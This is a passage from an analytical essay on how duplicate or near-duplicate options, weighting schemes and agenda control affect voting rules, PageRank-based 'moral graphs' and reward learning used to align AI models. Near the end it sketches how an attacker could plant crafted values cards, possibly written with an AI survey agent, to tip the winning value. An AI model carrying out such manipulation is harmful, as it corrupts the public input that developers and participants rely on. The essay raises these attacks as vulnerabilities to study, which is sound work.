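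- If a wins, then b should win when a drops out. But c beats b by 6 votes to 5.
- If b wins, then c should win when b drops out. But a beats c by 6 votes to 5.
- If c wins, then b should win when c drops out. But a beats b by 6 votes to 5.

A stricter threshold doesn't help. With 500 voters in each of the two large groups, the single odd voter is 0.1% of the electorate and the argument is the same.

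Delemazure doesn't find this very surprising. The odd voter ranks a first and b last, so it may be too much to expect b to win in a's place. The contradiction also depends on majorities of one vote, which would be rare in a large election but much more common in a moral graph with about 15 judgments per edge.

### A weaker requirement

Delemazure then considers a weaker requirement, under which only one of the two approximate clones has to be removable without changing the result. Ranked pairs meets this requirement in the 11-voter example, because a beats both other options head to head and still wins if b is removed.

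With four or more options, however, instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze's method all fail even this requirement, however small $\alpha$ is. One of Delemazure's examples, scaled to 100 voters, has these ballots:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 44 | d > a > b > c |
| 37 | c > a > b > d |
| 10 | b > c > a > d |
| 4 | d > c > a > b |
| 3 | c > a > d > b |
| 2 | a > b > d > c |

Of the 100 voters, 87 rank a and b next to each other. Ranked pairs accepts a over b (by a margin of 80) and then b over c (12). It skips c over a (8) because that would close a cycle. It then accepts a over d (4) and d over b (2), so a wins.

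Without a, d beats b, b beats c, and d wins. Without b, nothing blocks c's victory over a, and c wins. Schulze's method gives the same winners in all three cases. Adding equal numbers of voters to the two largest groups can bring $\alpha$ arbitrarily close to zero without changing any of these results.

If these options were value cards, merging a and b would change the winner to c if the merged card kept a's text, or to d if it kept b's. Replacing PageRank with ranked pairs would therefore not make deduplication harmless.

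The results are better with three options and a single winner. Instant runoff then meets the weaker requirement as long as $\alpha$ is at most 1/3, and ranked pairs and Schulze's method always meet it. Under ranked pairs, if there is no cycle, removing a losing option does not change the winner. If there is a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, with a and b as the approximate clones, the clone that can drop out depends on the winner. When c wins, b can drop out, because c still beats a. When a or b wins, a can drop out, because b still beats c.

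Delemazure extends this argument to any number of options if the top cycle has at most three members and no head-to-head contest is tied. The extended argument applies to every rule, including ranked pairs and Schulze's method, that always elects a member of the top cycle and ignores the options outside it. He cites research showing that most large elections have a Condorcet winner and that the top cycle rarely has more than three members in those that don't.

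The 2024 moral graph is sparse and most pairs of values have no result, so finding only one small cycle is not very reassuring. If missing comparisons count as ties, the graph violates the theorem's assumption thousands of times, and if they don't, the size of the top cycle is unknown.

### Machine-written statements and Scottish elections

These theorems describe what can go wrong. To find out how often it does, Delemazure removed options from real sets of ballots. The ballots closest to a moral graph came from a 2024 experiment by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, in which a language model drafted statements for small groups discussing topics such as climate change and universal basic income. The data contain 2,581 sets of ballots, each with five voters ranking four statements. The model wrote all four from the same participants' opinions, so they were often very similar. The experiment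 used Schulze's method to choose among them.

Exact clones appeared in 36.5% of these sets, compared with 17.3% when Delemazure generated the rankings at random. The difference is partly because many groups largely agreed on the ranking. But two machine-written texts on the same question can evidently be clones by Tideman's definition, at least when only five people rank them.

The Scottish data come from 1,070 local elections with between 3 and 14 candidates. Delemazure kept only the complete ballots, which left between 43 and 2,905 voters per election. None of the elections had exact clones, even though parties often ran several candidates. The closest pair in each election had an average $\alpha$ of 0.24. Where $\alpha$ was at most 0.2, the two candidates belonged to the same party 99.4% of the time.

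The table below gives the share of pairs that met the full requirement, meaning that removing either option left the result intact. Near-clones are pairs with $\alpha$ above zero and at most 0.2.

| Pairs tested | Instant runoff | Ranked pairs | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberations, exact clones | 100% | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Deliberations, near-clones | 85% | 83% | 73% | 71% |
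| Deliberations, all pairs | 62% | 62% | 48% | 54% |
| Scottish elections, near-clones | 94% | 94% | 84% | 84% |
| Scottish elections, all pairs | 76% | 78% | 66% | 72% |

(The caption in Delemazure's paper describes these figures as the shares that break the requirement. They must be the shares that satisfy it, since instant runoff and ranked pairs score 100% on exact clones.)

The clone-independent rules do help with near-clones. In the deliberations, removing one of a pair of near-clones changed the result 15% to 17% of the time under instant runoff and ranked pairs, compared with 27% to 29% under plurality and Borda. In Scotland, the failure rate fell from 16% to 6%. Delemazure also tested 48 figure skating competitions, where all four rules passed for every near-clone pair, but most of those competitions had such a clear winner that no removal could change the result.

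A failure rate of 15% is still high for a procedure that might merge hundreds of cards. It may overstate the problem for larger groups, because with five voters a near-clone is a pair that exactly one voter separates, and that voter has a fifth of the votes. The Scottish figures are probably a better guide to what would happen if hundreds of people ranked every value. But nobody in the deliberations was adding statements to change the winner, and someone who tried to could look for the rare cases that the theorems describe.

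The weaker requirement held much more often, for 96% of near-clone pairs in the deliberations under both instant runoff and ranked pairs. But under instant runoff, it failed less often for pairs that no voter ranked together (3%) than for pairs with an $\alpha$ of 0.4 (5%). When two statements are far apart, one of them is often a clear loser, and removing it doesn't change the result. Delemazure concludes that the weaker requirement may be too weak to mean much in practice.

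### Is there a better rule?

Delemazure leaves open whether any sensible rule can handle approximate clones when there are four or more options. Goto (2026) narrows the search a little in *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance*, which studies rules that award points by position, such as plurality and Borda. He adds an exact clone to the ballot and assumes a fixed share of voters prefers the original to its clone. If that share is strictly between 0 and 1 and there can be four or more options, the only such rule whose result among the original options never changes is one that always declares a tie.

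Plurality is clone-independent if every voter prefers the original to the clone, because the clone then gets no first-place votes. This could happen when everyone considers one card a poorer version of another. But participants will often disagree about two wordings of the same value, and Goto's result then rules out every points-based method. The result doesn't cover methods based on head-to-head margins.

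The rule could also choose at random. A maximal lottery gives each option a probability of winning, set so that no other lottery would beat it on average in head-to-head comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that exact clones don't distort maximal lotteries, but approximate clones can, however close they are. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes a variant that also resists clones strictly inferior to the original. This would be useful in a moral graph, where PageRank can raise a value's score because someone wrote a worse version of it.

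Delemazure suggests requiring only that the probabilities change by a small amount when an approximate clone is removed. Maximal lotteries don't satisfy this either. With the 11 voters above, a wins with certainty, but if a is removed, c wins with certainty. Any rule, random or not, that always follows a majority of one vote between two options fails on the same example.

Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice would meet the condition. When one of two approximate clones leaves, only voters who separate them can switch their first choice to an outsider, so the outsiders' combined chance of winning rises by at most $\alpha$. But developers would train a model on one randomly chosen participant's favorite value, and the rule would ignore judgments about which values are wiser.

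Ranked pairs would be more practical for choosing among a few finalists in each context. Five finalists form ten pairs, so 50 participants making three comparisons each could supply 15 judgments per pair. PageRank could still produce the shortlist. If A were split into two copies, both would make the list along with B, and people would then compare A with B directly. The final vote would need a question that participants can answer about unrelated values, such as which one ChatGPT should follow. Several versions of B could push A off the list, so the shortlist would still need protection against duplicates.

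## Weighting duplicates instead of merging them

Another way to protect a ranking from duplicates is to keep every card in the graph and adjust how much weight each one starts with. Whether duplicates should lose weight depends on an argument that merging takes for granted:

1. The number of descriptions a value has is an accident of wording.
2. A ranking of values should not depend on accidents of wording.
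3. So an extra description of a value should add nothing to any score.

### Counting people and counting descriptions

The first premise is plausible for text that language models generate. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model's answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few types, so the same answer recurs with its explanations reordered or with more padding. The number of variants then depends at least as much on how the answers are sampled and filtered as on what people prefer.

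Values cards are different, because each card in the 2024 trial came from an interview with a different person. If 40 people independently describe a concern for a child's curiosity, their similar cards show that many people care about it.

That objection is a good reason to count people, but not descriptions. The 40 cards could become one node or four, depending on the cut-off for a match, while the number of holders stays at 40. So the first premise is true of nodes but not of holders. The conclusion should be that an extra description adds nothing by itself, although the person who holds it might add something.

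Merging with equal baselines discards both counts. Among participants who had had or considered an abortion, "Informed Autonomy" had about 13 holders and the other values averaged about 2.5, but equal baselines give them all the same starting weight.

### Holder-count baselines

The simplest way to count people is to set each card's baseline weight to its number of holders. PageRank allows this, since Was and Skibski treat the baseline as importance that comes from outside the graph, such as how much a web page is trusted.

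Suppose C, one of the three values below B in the A/B graph, has three holders and every other value has one. As a single node, C has a score of 3 and passes 2.55 to B. The other two values below B pass 0.85 each, and B's own baseline adds 1, for a total of 5.25. If C is instead split into three nodes with one holder each, each node passes 0.85 and B still scores 5.25, as Node Redirect implies.

| Baselines | B's score with C as one node | B's score with C as three nodes |
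|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.55 | 5.25 |
| Number of holders | 5.25 | 5.25 |

A scores 4.40 throughout. With holder counts, B wins whether or not the software notices that the three cards match.

This works only if the copies have the same outgoing edges. If nobody has compared one of the three copies with B, its holder's weight isn't passed on, and B drops to 4.40 and ties with A. Gaps like this would be common in a graph as sparse as the one from 2024.

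Holder counts also don't prevent a winning value from losing when its support is split between duplicates. Suppose A has two holders and every other value has one. As a single node, A scores 5.40. As two nodes, each copy scores 2.70 and loses to B, which has 3.55. Adding the copies' scores gives 5.40 again, but someone first has to identify them as copies. Still, there is less to check, because duplicates would matter mainly among the contenders. A person could read the top ten cards in each context and compare all 45 pairs, although a value split into many copies might not reach the top ten.

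A very popular value can also outrank the value that people judged wiser. If C has 20 holders, it scores 20, while B scores 1 + 1.70 + 17 = 19.70. This could easily happen, since the trial's 85 values had almost six holders each on average and some probably had far more. One fix is to subtract each value's baseline before ranking, so only the score it receives from other values counts. B then scores 18.70 and C scores 0.

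### Should C's holders count for B?

Even with that fix, B benefits from the popularity of C, a value that people consider less wise. This makes sense if C's holders would support B. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89% of participants with a less wise value endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. If that is right, passing their weight to the winning value resembles a proxy vote.

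But in the main text of the same paper, the 89% are participants who thought their value's position was fair. A participant can think their value lost fairly and still prefer it.

A more basic objection is that holder counts don't measure how wise a value is. If 100 people hold a value that B improves on, and five hold a value that A improves on, more people could learn something from B, but B isn't necessarily wiser than A. Klingefjord and colleagues chose PageRank partly to avoid picking the most popular values, and weighting by holder counts makes popularity matter again. It also rewards anyone who can recruit extra participants or create fake ones.

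Developers could ask participants whether they want their support to go to a value that others judged wiser than theirs, instead of assuming that they do. The trial already showed participants such a value, so it could have included this question. The baseline that C passes on would then include only the holders who agreed. Without this question, holder counts are better suited to a graph meant to represent people than to one meant to find the wisest value.

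### Weights that fall as cards crowd together

A different approach ignores the number of holders and reduces a card's weight when other cards are similar to it. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) developed it in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, mainly for AI benchmarks that combine many tasks. If several tasks are nearly identical, a model that is good at them gets too high a total score.

The method needs a distance between every two items. A weighting function then gives every item in a set a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. Berriaud and Wattenhofer want this function to satisfy three main principles:

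- **Symmetry:** items in symmetric positions have equal weights. If all items are equally far apart, for example, they all weigh the same.
- **Continuity:** moving the items slightly changes their weights only slightly.
- **Clone-proofness:** items that are very close together have nearly equal weights, and adding a near-copy of an item has almost no effect on the weights of distant items.

Clones here are items a small distance apart, whatever voters think of them.

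Their construction treats every point in the space as an imaginary voter. Each voter splits one vote equally among all items within a distance $r$, and an item's weight is its share of all the votes:

$$g_r(S)(x) = \frac{1}{\mu(B_r(S))} \int_{B_r(x)} \frac{dz}{|\{y \in S : d(y,z) < r\}|}$$

Here $S$ is the set of items, $B_r(x)$ is the region within distance $r$ of item $x$, and $B_r(S)$ is the region within distance $r$ of at least one item. $\mu$ is size, such as length on a line or volume in three dimensions.

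Suppose three cards lie on a line, with X at 0, its near-copy X′ at 0.1 and an unrelated card Y at 2. Let $r$ be 0.5.

1. The voters near X and X′ fill the stretch from −0.5 to 0.6, which has a length of 1.1. The voters near Y fill a stretch of length 1, so there are 2.1 units of votes in total.
2. X and X′ share the voters between −0.4 and 0.5, which gives each card 0.45. Each also has 0.1 to itself, for a total of 0.55.
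3. Dividing by 2.1 gives X and X′ weights of about 0.262 each, and Y a weight of 0.476.

Before X′ was added, X and Y each had a weight of 0.5. Adding the near-copy lowers Y's weight by only 0.024, to 0.476, while equal weights for all three cards would have lowered it to 0.333.

As X′ moves away from X, Y's weight falls gradually, reaching one third when X and X′ are 1 apart. With merging, the whole drop happens at the cut-off. The weights also don't depend on the order in which cards arrive. The cards at 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which merged into one node or two depending on which came first, have weights of about 0.37, 0.26 and 0.37 whatever the order.

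Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that requiring near-copies always to share exactly the weight the original had conflicts with treating near-copies alike. Take one isolated card and a tight group of three. By symmetry, the isolated card and the group should each get about half the weight. If two cards in the group almost coincide, exact sharing gives them 1/8 each and the third card 1/4. These weights stay the same however small the group becomes, so the third card weighs twice as much as each of the other two even when all three are practically identical. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore give up exact sharing, so a near-copy can take some weight from a third card nearby.

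They prove that their construction satisfies the axioms for ordinary straight-line distance in any number of dimensions. That distance works for text embeddings, but $r$ becomes hard to choose. On a line, two cards share half their voters when they are $r$ apart. In many dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so the overlap between two balls shrinks much faster as they move apart. With 1,536 dimensions, a common length for an embedding, two cards only $0.1r$ apart share about 5% of their voters and count as almost unrelated. For cards to share half their voters at a given distance, $r$ has to be about 30 times that distance.

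### What these weights do to the A/B graph

Researchers could use the weights as PageRank baselines, scaled so that an isolated card starts with 1. If C has two exact duplicates, each of the three cards starts with 1/3. Together they pass 0.85 to B, which scores 3.55, and A wins. This gives the same result as merging but keeps every card.

The weights don't help a winner that has been split into copies, because they don't combine the copies' incoming edges. If A has two identical copies and all four lower values point to both, each copy starts with 1/2 and scores 2.20, less than the 2.70 it scored with equal baselines.

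By design, the weights also don't reflect how many people wrote similar cards. If 100 people write nearly identical cards, those cards together weigh about as much as one unusual card from one person. This is harmless for benchmarks because, as Berriaud and Wattenhofer note, nothing requires equal treatment of tasks. Participants in a democratic process have a much stronger claim to equal treatment. With these weights, they would also gain influence by describing their values in an unusual way.

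The choice between holder counts and clone-proof weights therefore depends mostly on whether the number of people with a value should matter. If it should, clone-proof weights are unsuitable even with a perfect distance measure.

### Near-identical answers in reward learning

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study a similar problem at the training stage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns a score for each answer from those choices. Its standard form assumes that an annotator prefers answer $x$ to answer $y$ with probability

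$$p(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}}$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward of $x$. Training looks for the rewards that best fit the annotators' choices.

If annotators disagree, a single set of rewards can't fit them all. The learned rewards then rank answers by their average win rate against the others, much like the Borda count, and have the same weakness.

Procaccia and colleagues prove this with an example in which 40% of annotators tend to rank a > b > c, 30% c > a > b and 30% b > c > a. Answer a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. The table shows the average win rates, counting each answer's comparison with itself as one half.

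| Answer | Without a copy of c | With a copy of c | With c and its copy sharing one weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Adding a copy of c moves first place from a to b, because b usually beats c and therefore usually beats the copy too. Training can magnify this change. Halpern and colleagues explain that when developers strongly optimize a model for reward, even a small difference in reward between two answers can greatly change how often the model gives each one.

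Procaccia and colleagues call a learning method robust to approximate clones if adding a new answer close enough to an existing one changes the rewards as little as anyone likes. Formally, for every set of answers and every $\delta > 0$ there must be an $\epsilon > 0$ such that, if the new answer $x'$ is within $\epsilon$ of an old answer $x$,

$$|\hat r'(x) - \hat r'(x')| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad |\hat r(y) - \hat r'(y)| \le \delta \text{ for every old answer } y$$

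Here $\hat r$ and $\hat r'$ are the learned rewards before and after the addition. The condition applies only if the share of annotators in the data who prefer one answer to another matches the share in the whole population. With less data, a near-copy may rightly change the rewards, because it brings new judgments. The same is true of a duplicate values card, which is another reason to doubt that duplicates should add nothing.

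This robustness is compatible with Delemazure's finding that the clone independence of instant runoff and ranked pairs generally doesn't extend to approximate clones, because that finding is about which answer wins. A tiny change in rewards can change the winner if two answers are almost tied.

### The weighted estimator

Standard reward learning isn't robust in this sense. Procaccia and colleagues repair it by giving each answer a weight $w$, the fraction of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. They then choose the rewards that minimize

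$$-\sum_{x,y} w(x)\,w(y)\,p(x \succ y)\,\log \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+e^{r(y)}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\,r(x)^2$$

In this formula, $p(x \succ y)$ is the observed share of choices for $x$ over $y$. The first sum penalizes rewards that predict those choices badly. The second sum, with strength $\lambda$, keeps the rewards from growing too large. If all the weights are equal, the ranking is the same as in standard reward learning. If c and its copy share one weight, a wins again, as the last column of the table shows.

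Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted estimator is robust to approximate clones if there is a constant $K$ such that no annotator's rewards for two answers differ by more than $K$ times the distance between them.

Procaccia and colleagues also tested the estimator on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art overtook it when the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted estimator, adding near-copies hardly changed the averages. The test illustrates the theorem but provides little evidence of how often near-copies cause trouble in practice. It used one prompt and no human annotators, and the researchers don't expect ordinary descriptions of Paris to fall into such distinct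 groups.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer criticize the weights themselves. In one of Procaccia and colleagues' examples, three answers lie at corners of a unit square, and the one at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.375. After a near-copy is added at (0.9, 1), the copy has a weight of 0.395 and the original's falls to 0.025. This uneven split does little harm in reward learning if annotators have compared both answers with all the others and treat the two alike, because then only their combined weight matters.

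It could do real harm in a moral graph. Suppose C has an edge to B, and someone adds a near-copy of C that nobody has compared with anything. With these weights, the copy could take almost all of C's baseline, and B would lose almost everything it received from C. With Berriaud and Wattenhofer's weights, a single near-copy could take only about half of C's baseline.

### What researchers would have to show

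No theorem in either paper covers PageRank. One changed vote can create or delete an edge, so edges don't change smoothly when a card moves, even if baselines do. A proof of robustness would probably need edges whose strength grows with the share of participants who said yes. It would also need a way to combine the support of copies, or a winner whose support is split among them would still lose.

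The weighted estimator requires comparisons between all pairs of answers, but most pairs of values in the 2024 trial were never compared. In the Paris test, each description appeared in only one comparison, and a neural network filled the gaps by generalizing from the embeddings. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers first so that each group has more comparisons, but that would reintroduce merging and its similarity cut-off.

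Researchers would also have to show that people treat nearby cards alike. They could take 20 canonical cards and write two new versions of each, one reworded and one with a short restriction such as "only with fellow Christians". Participants would judge all three versions against the same other values. If the restricted cards are closer to the originals than the reworded cards, but participants' judgments of them differ more from their judgments of the originals, the distance measure is unsuitable. Researchers could then rank the values with and without the new cards and check whether either weighting method keeps the same winner.

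### Who chooses the distance

Berriaud and Wattenhofer let users of their method choose how to measure distance. Procaccia and colleagues suggest the distance between text embeddings as a reasonable option, but users of their method must also define the space of all possible answers.

Similarity between values can also be measured without embeddings. *Alexandria* (2025) describes a library of 78 values that people can use to re-rank their social media feeds. To build it, the researchers measured how strongly each pair of values was correlated across tweets and merged the strongly correlated ones. They accept that some of the merged values are arguably distinct, because a finer-grained library would be harder for users to manage. By this measure, religious devotion and family loyalty might be near-duplicates if they usually appear in the same tweets, even though their descriptions have little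 in common.

The choice of distance measure or $r$ can decide the winner even when the cards and judgments stay the same. Suppose C and its two near-duplicates lie on a line with gaps of 0.3, every other card is isolated, and $r$ is 0.5. The three cards then have a combined baseline of 1.6, so B scores 4.06 and A wins with 4.40. A measure that doubles every distance raises the combined baseline to 2.2 and B's score to 4.57, so B wins. Halving $r$ while keeping the original distances has the same effect.

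## Who decides which values are compared

The choice of a distance measure can change the winner even if nobody changes a judgment. Political scientists call this kind of influence agenda power, which is the ability to affect a result without casting a vote, by deciding which options a group considers, compares or sees. Whoever writes the merging prompt for a moral graph has this power, and so does whoever picks the scenarios, even if they mean no harm.

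### Steering a vote from the chair

In some cases a chair can lead a group to an option that every member likes less than another one on the table. Take three voters and four options:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a > d > c > b |
| 2 | b > a > d > c |
| 3 | c > b > a > d |

The chair calls a vote between a and b, puts the winner against c, and then puts that winner against d. b beats a, c beats b, and d beats c, each by two votes to one. The group ends up with d, although all three voters prefer a to d.

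McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that this can happen on a much larger scale. His options are points in a space with several dimensions, such as levels of spending on two programs. *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, a short online guide to the proof, explains that if the space has no equilibrium outcome, every point belongs to one big cycle. A chair can then get from any policy to any other through a series of majority votes. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, showed under only weak assumptions about preferences that agendas can reach virtually any point, including ones like d.

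Real chairs have less freedom than this suggests. Later theorists found that it is much easier to steer a vote towards the center of opinion than away from it. Voters can also look ahead and vote strategically, which theorists long thought weakened the chair considerably. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that this result covers only one type of agenda. Legislatures often use other types, under which the agenda matters more even if everyone votes strategically.

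Plott and Levine (1978, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*) had a practical reason to study agendas, because their flying club was about to choose a new fleet of aircraft. Preliminary meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. Members disagreed strongly and would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda, which they arranged so that each question divided the remaining fleets into groups and each vote eliminated some of them. The club chose the fleet they had been aiming for.

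They then ran experiments with smaller sets of options, using letters of the alphabet so that participants' feelings about airplanes would not affect the results. Participants earned an amount that depended on the letter their group chose, and each knew only their own payoffs. One agenda had the same mathematical structure as the club's, with payoffs meant to make the group somewhat harder to influence. Plott and Levine concluded that within a range of circumstances, someone can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They did not know how wide that range was. An earlier report on the same project, *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (Levine and Plott, 1975), describes the agenda's influence as systematic enough to model mathematically.

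The next example shows how grouping works, and it doesn't need a cycle:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | a > c > b |
| 35 | b > c > a |
| 20 | c > b > a |
| 5 | c > a > b |

Option c beats a by 60 to 40 and b by 65 to 35. If the chair first asks "a, or one of the other two?", and people vote for the group that contains their favorite, a drops out by 60 to 40 and c then beats b. If the chair instead starts with the equally neutral-sounding question "c, or one of the other two?", c drops out by 75 to 25 and b then beats a by 55 to 45.

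A chair can also change the list itself. In 1992, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick studied how hard it is for a chair who knows all the ballots to make a favorite win by adding or deleting candidates. Under plurality, both problems are NP-hard, so a chair facing many candidates may have no fast method. If the winner must beat everyone head to head, adding candidates never helps, because a newcomer can't undo the favorite's existing defeats. Deleting candidates is easy under that rule, since the chair just removes whoever beats the favorite. How much protection a rule offers therefore depends on the kind of tampering. Computational hardness is weak protection for a moral graph in any case, because its organizers can recompute the ranking in seconds and try different versions.

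Candidates have some of this power too. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton proved in 2001 that, with at least three candidates who don't vote, only a dictatorial rule can both elect any candidate whom all voters put first and ensure that no candidate ever gets a result they like better by withdrawing. Participants in a moral graph are in a similar position, since someone who suspects that two similar cards would split their support could describe a different value in the interview.

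Clone independence does not protect against an omitted option. In the 100 ballots above, c is not a clone of a or b. If c is left off the ballot, b wins 55 to 45 under both ranked pairs and Schulze's method, and nothing in the result shows that an option is missing. The criterion limits only how adding or removing a duplicate can affect the result. It can't extend to options that differ from all the others, because adding a better option should change the winner.

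### What the organizers and GPT-4 decided in 2024

Klingefjord and colleagues define their procedure as a function:

$$MGE:(S,U)\to(C,V,E)$$

The moral graph process takes scenarios $S$ and participants $U$ as inputs and produces contexts $C$, values $V$ and edges $E$. The organizers choose both inputs and write the prompts that turn them into these outputs.

*Participatory Moral AI Is Not Neutral* (2026) makes a similar point about projects that poll people on moral dilemmas and train a policy on the votes. Before anyone votes, developers decide which features go to a vote, whom to sample and how to frame the questions. All three decisions have counterparts in a moral graph. But the decisions the paper describes come before voting, while in a moral graph a language model exercises much of the agenda power during the process, when it merges values and selects which ones to compare.

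The three scenarios were deliberately divisive, and their wording suggested some values more than others. The user in the abortion scenario says she is a Christian, and the resulting graph has a branch about religion, whose winning value is "Faith-anchored personal growth". If she had mentioned her job instead, participants might have built a branch about work. The parent asks how to make a boy "behave properly", which invites answers about discipline. In *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) review the OpenAI program that supported the moral graph work and question an even earlier choice. They argue that the program took for granted that participation should scale up and should be about a single model. Participants in the trial who thought ChatGPT shouldn't advise on abortion at all had no way to express that as an edge in the graph.

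**Contexts.** A language model wrote the context labels, and each context has its own winner, so the labeling can affect which value wins. In the A/B graph, four lesser values point to A and three to B. If all seven edges share one context, A wins it. Suppose the model instead uses two labels, "When motivation is an issue" and "When a child is upset". Three of A's edges and one of B's get the first label, and the rest get the second. A wins the first context by 3.55 to 1.85, but B wins the second by 2.70 to 1.85. A chatbot would then follow B in some conversations, even though the judgments are the same.

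Context labels also matter when a chatbot uses the graph. In a demonstration by Klingefjord and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote a context for each stage of a conversation and searched the graph's edges for matching ones. The context it wrote therefore affected which value comparisons applied to the conversation. Contexts can also have near-duplicates ("When a child lacks motivation" would be one), but the paper describes a procedure only for merging values, not contexts.

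**Merging and grouping.** The merging prompt determines which cards are separate options. The grouping prompt then severely limits which cards can be compared, because GPT-4 writes stories only about pairs within a group. If the 85 values formed 17 groups of five, each group would contain 10 pairs, for 170 pairs. Participants would never see the other 3,400 pairs, or 95% of the total.

Most of those omissions are probably sensible, because few people could say whether curiosity is wiser than an accurate account of the weapons at the Capitol. But the prompt can also separate two values that belong together, and adding participants can't then connect them.

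When GPT-4 writes a story, it is prompted to explain what a move to the second value clarified, but not to judge whether it clarified anything. A participant who disagrees can answer no, but under the 2024 procedure that doesn't create an edge in the opposite direction, which would require GPT-4 to write the reverse story. The direction of each story is therefore part of the agenda. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that real accounts from users' chats could eventually replace the generated stories. That would help keep participants from being persuaded by invented stories, but someone would still have to select the accounts.

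Software gave each participant the stories closest to their own value, so a story about two religious values went mainly to people with religious values. Suppose 14 of the 20 participants closest to a story would say yes, but only 24 of the other 80 would. Asking only those 20 would produce an edge, with 70% in favor. Asking a random sample of all 100 probably would not, since only 38% of them would say yes.

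Assigning comparisons by closeness isn't neutral, because it gives each value a different electorate. It's unclear whether the people who live by a value are the better electorate for it. They may notice improvements that others miss, and the moral graph is meant to surface such expertise, but they may also share a blind spot.

It also spreads attention unevenly. With at most 1,500 judgments and two values in each story, the average value could appear about 35 times, but a value unlike anyone else's might not appear at all. It would then keep only its baseline weight, a score of 1 in the A/B graph, however wise people might have found it. Under the Node Deletion axiom of Was and Skibski, removing a node without edges leaves every other PageRank score the same, so nobody could tell from the other scores that the value had been in the graph.

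Missing stories can also change the winner without isolating any important value. If GPT-4 never writes the stories that connect two of the four lesser values to A, A's score falls from 4.40 to 2.70, and B wins with 3.55.

### The hottest and newest cards

The side task in which participants picked values that suited their chosen scenario used a different selection rule. Software collected the 12 "hottest" cards, meaning those with the most votes per showing, and the 12 newest. It then showed each participant the six of these closest to their own value.

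This task didn't create edges, so it didn't affect PageRank. Participants in the task chose about 38% of the cards, whether or not the cards came from their own scenario.

Rules like this create feedback, because a card needs votes to stay visible but can get them only while it is visible. Suppose nearly every interview is still producing a new card. A card is then among the 12 newest for only about 12 participants. If each of them saw a random six of the 24, about three would see the card. Even if 38% of people would choose it, the chance that none of those three does is $0.62^3$, or about 24%. In that case its rate is zero, so it leaves the list when newer cards arrive and may never be shown again. A card whose rate starts too high by chance stays on the list, where further votes gradually correct it, so the errors that remain tend to be underestimates.

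The feedback also weakens the finding about other scenarios. Cards that people rarely chose dropped out of the "hottest" list, so the 38% comes partly from cards that had already done well. Adding a few randomly chosen cards to each participant's six would have fixed this with little effort. If developers used the same rule to choose stories, it could seriously affect the ranking itself, since a value that left the list would stop gaining edges.

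### Duplicates on purpose

In India's 2014 election, the politician Chandu Lal Sahu ran against ten independent candidates with almost the same name as his. He still won, by little more than 1,200 votes. Clone independence would not have helped him much, because his supporters did not rank the namesakes next to him. The danger was that some of them would vote for the wrong Sahu by mistake. Participants who skim could make the same mistake with two values cards that share a title.

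On the web, the usual trick against PageRank is a link farm. A site owner creates many pages whose main purpose is to link to one target. The Edge Multiplication axiom doesn't prevent this, and Was and Skibski acknowledge that a page can raise its score by changing its links. If $k$ farm pages link only to the target and the target links back to all of them, its score $x$ satisfies

$$x = 1 + ak\left(1 + \frac{ax}{k}\right), \quad \text{so} \quad x = \frac{1+ak}{1-a^2}$$

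With ten farm pages and $a = 0.85$, the target scores about 34. Without the links back, it scores 9.5, and without the farm, it scores 1.

The links back would create cycles in a moral graph, and the 2024 trial ignored the edges of the one cycle it found. The rest of the trick still works. Although edges need votes from participants, an attacker may not have to forge any. Suppose B is "Fostering a Healthy Family Environment" and someone wants it to beat A. They take the survey twice and describe two cruder family values, perhaps one about keeping the house quiet and one about avoiding arguments at dinner. These are different enough not to be merged, but close enough to B to be put in its group. GPT-4 then writes stories in which someone moves from each cruder value to B. Ordinary participants vote for these edges because B is wiser than the cruder values. B now has five edges and beats A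 by 5.25 to 4.40.

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values cards are somewhat hard to fake, because people learn what a value makes them pay attention to only by living by it. This is a reasonable argument about people repeating a slogan, but it is much less convincing when a language model can answer the interviewer. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that an AI agent built to answer online surveys passed 99.8% of the attention checks. Such an agent could surely invent a personal story about homework, and the interviewing model would turn it into a card as polished as any other.

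The 2024 trial doesn't provide evidence either way. In its robustness test, participants with more ideological opening messages felt as well represented as the others. The paper leaves hackers and sophisticated bad actors to later work, and says that malicious ideological participants will require other measures.

### How Collective Constitutional AI handled similar statements

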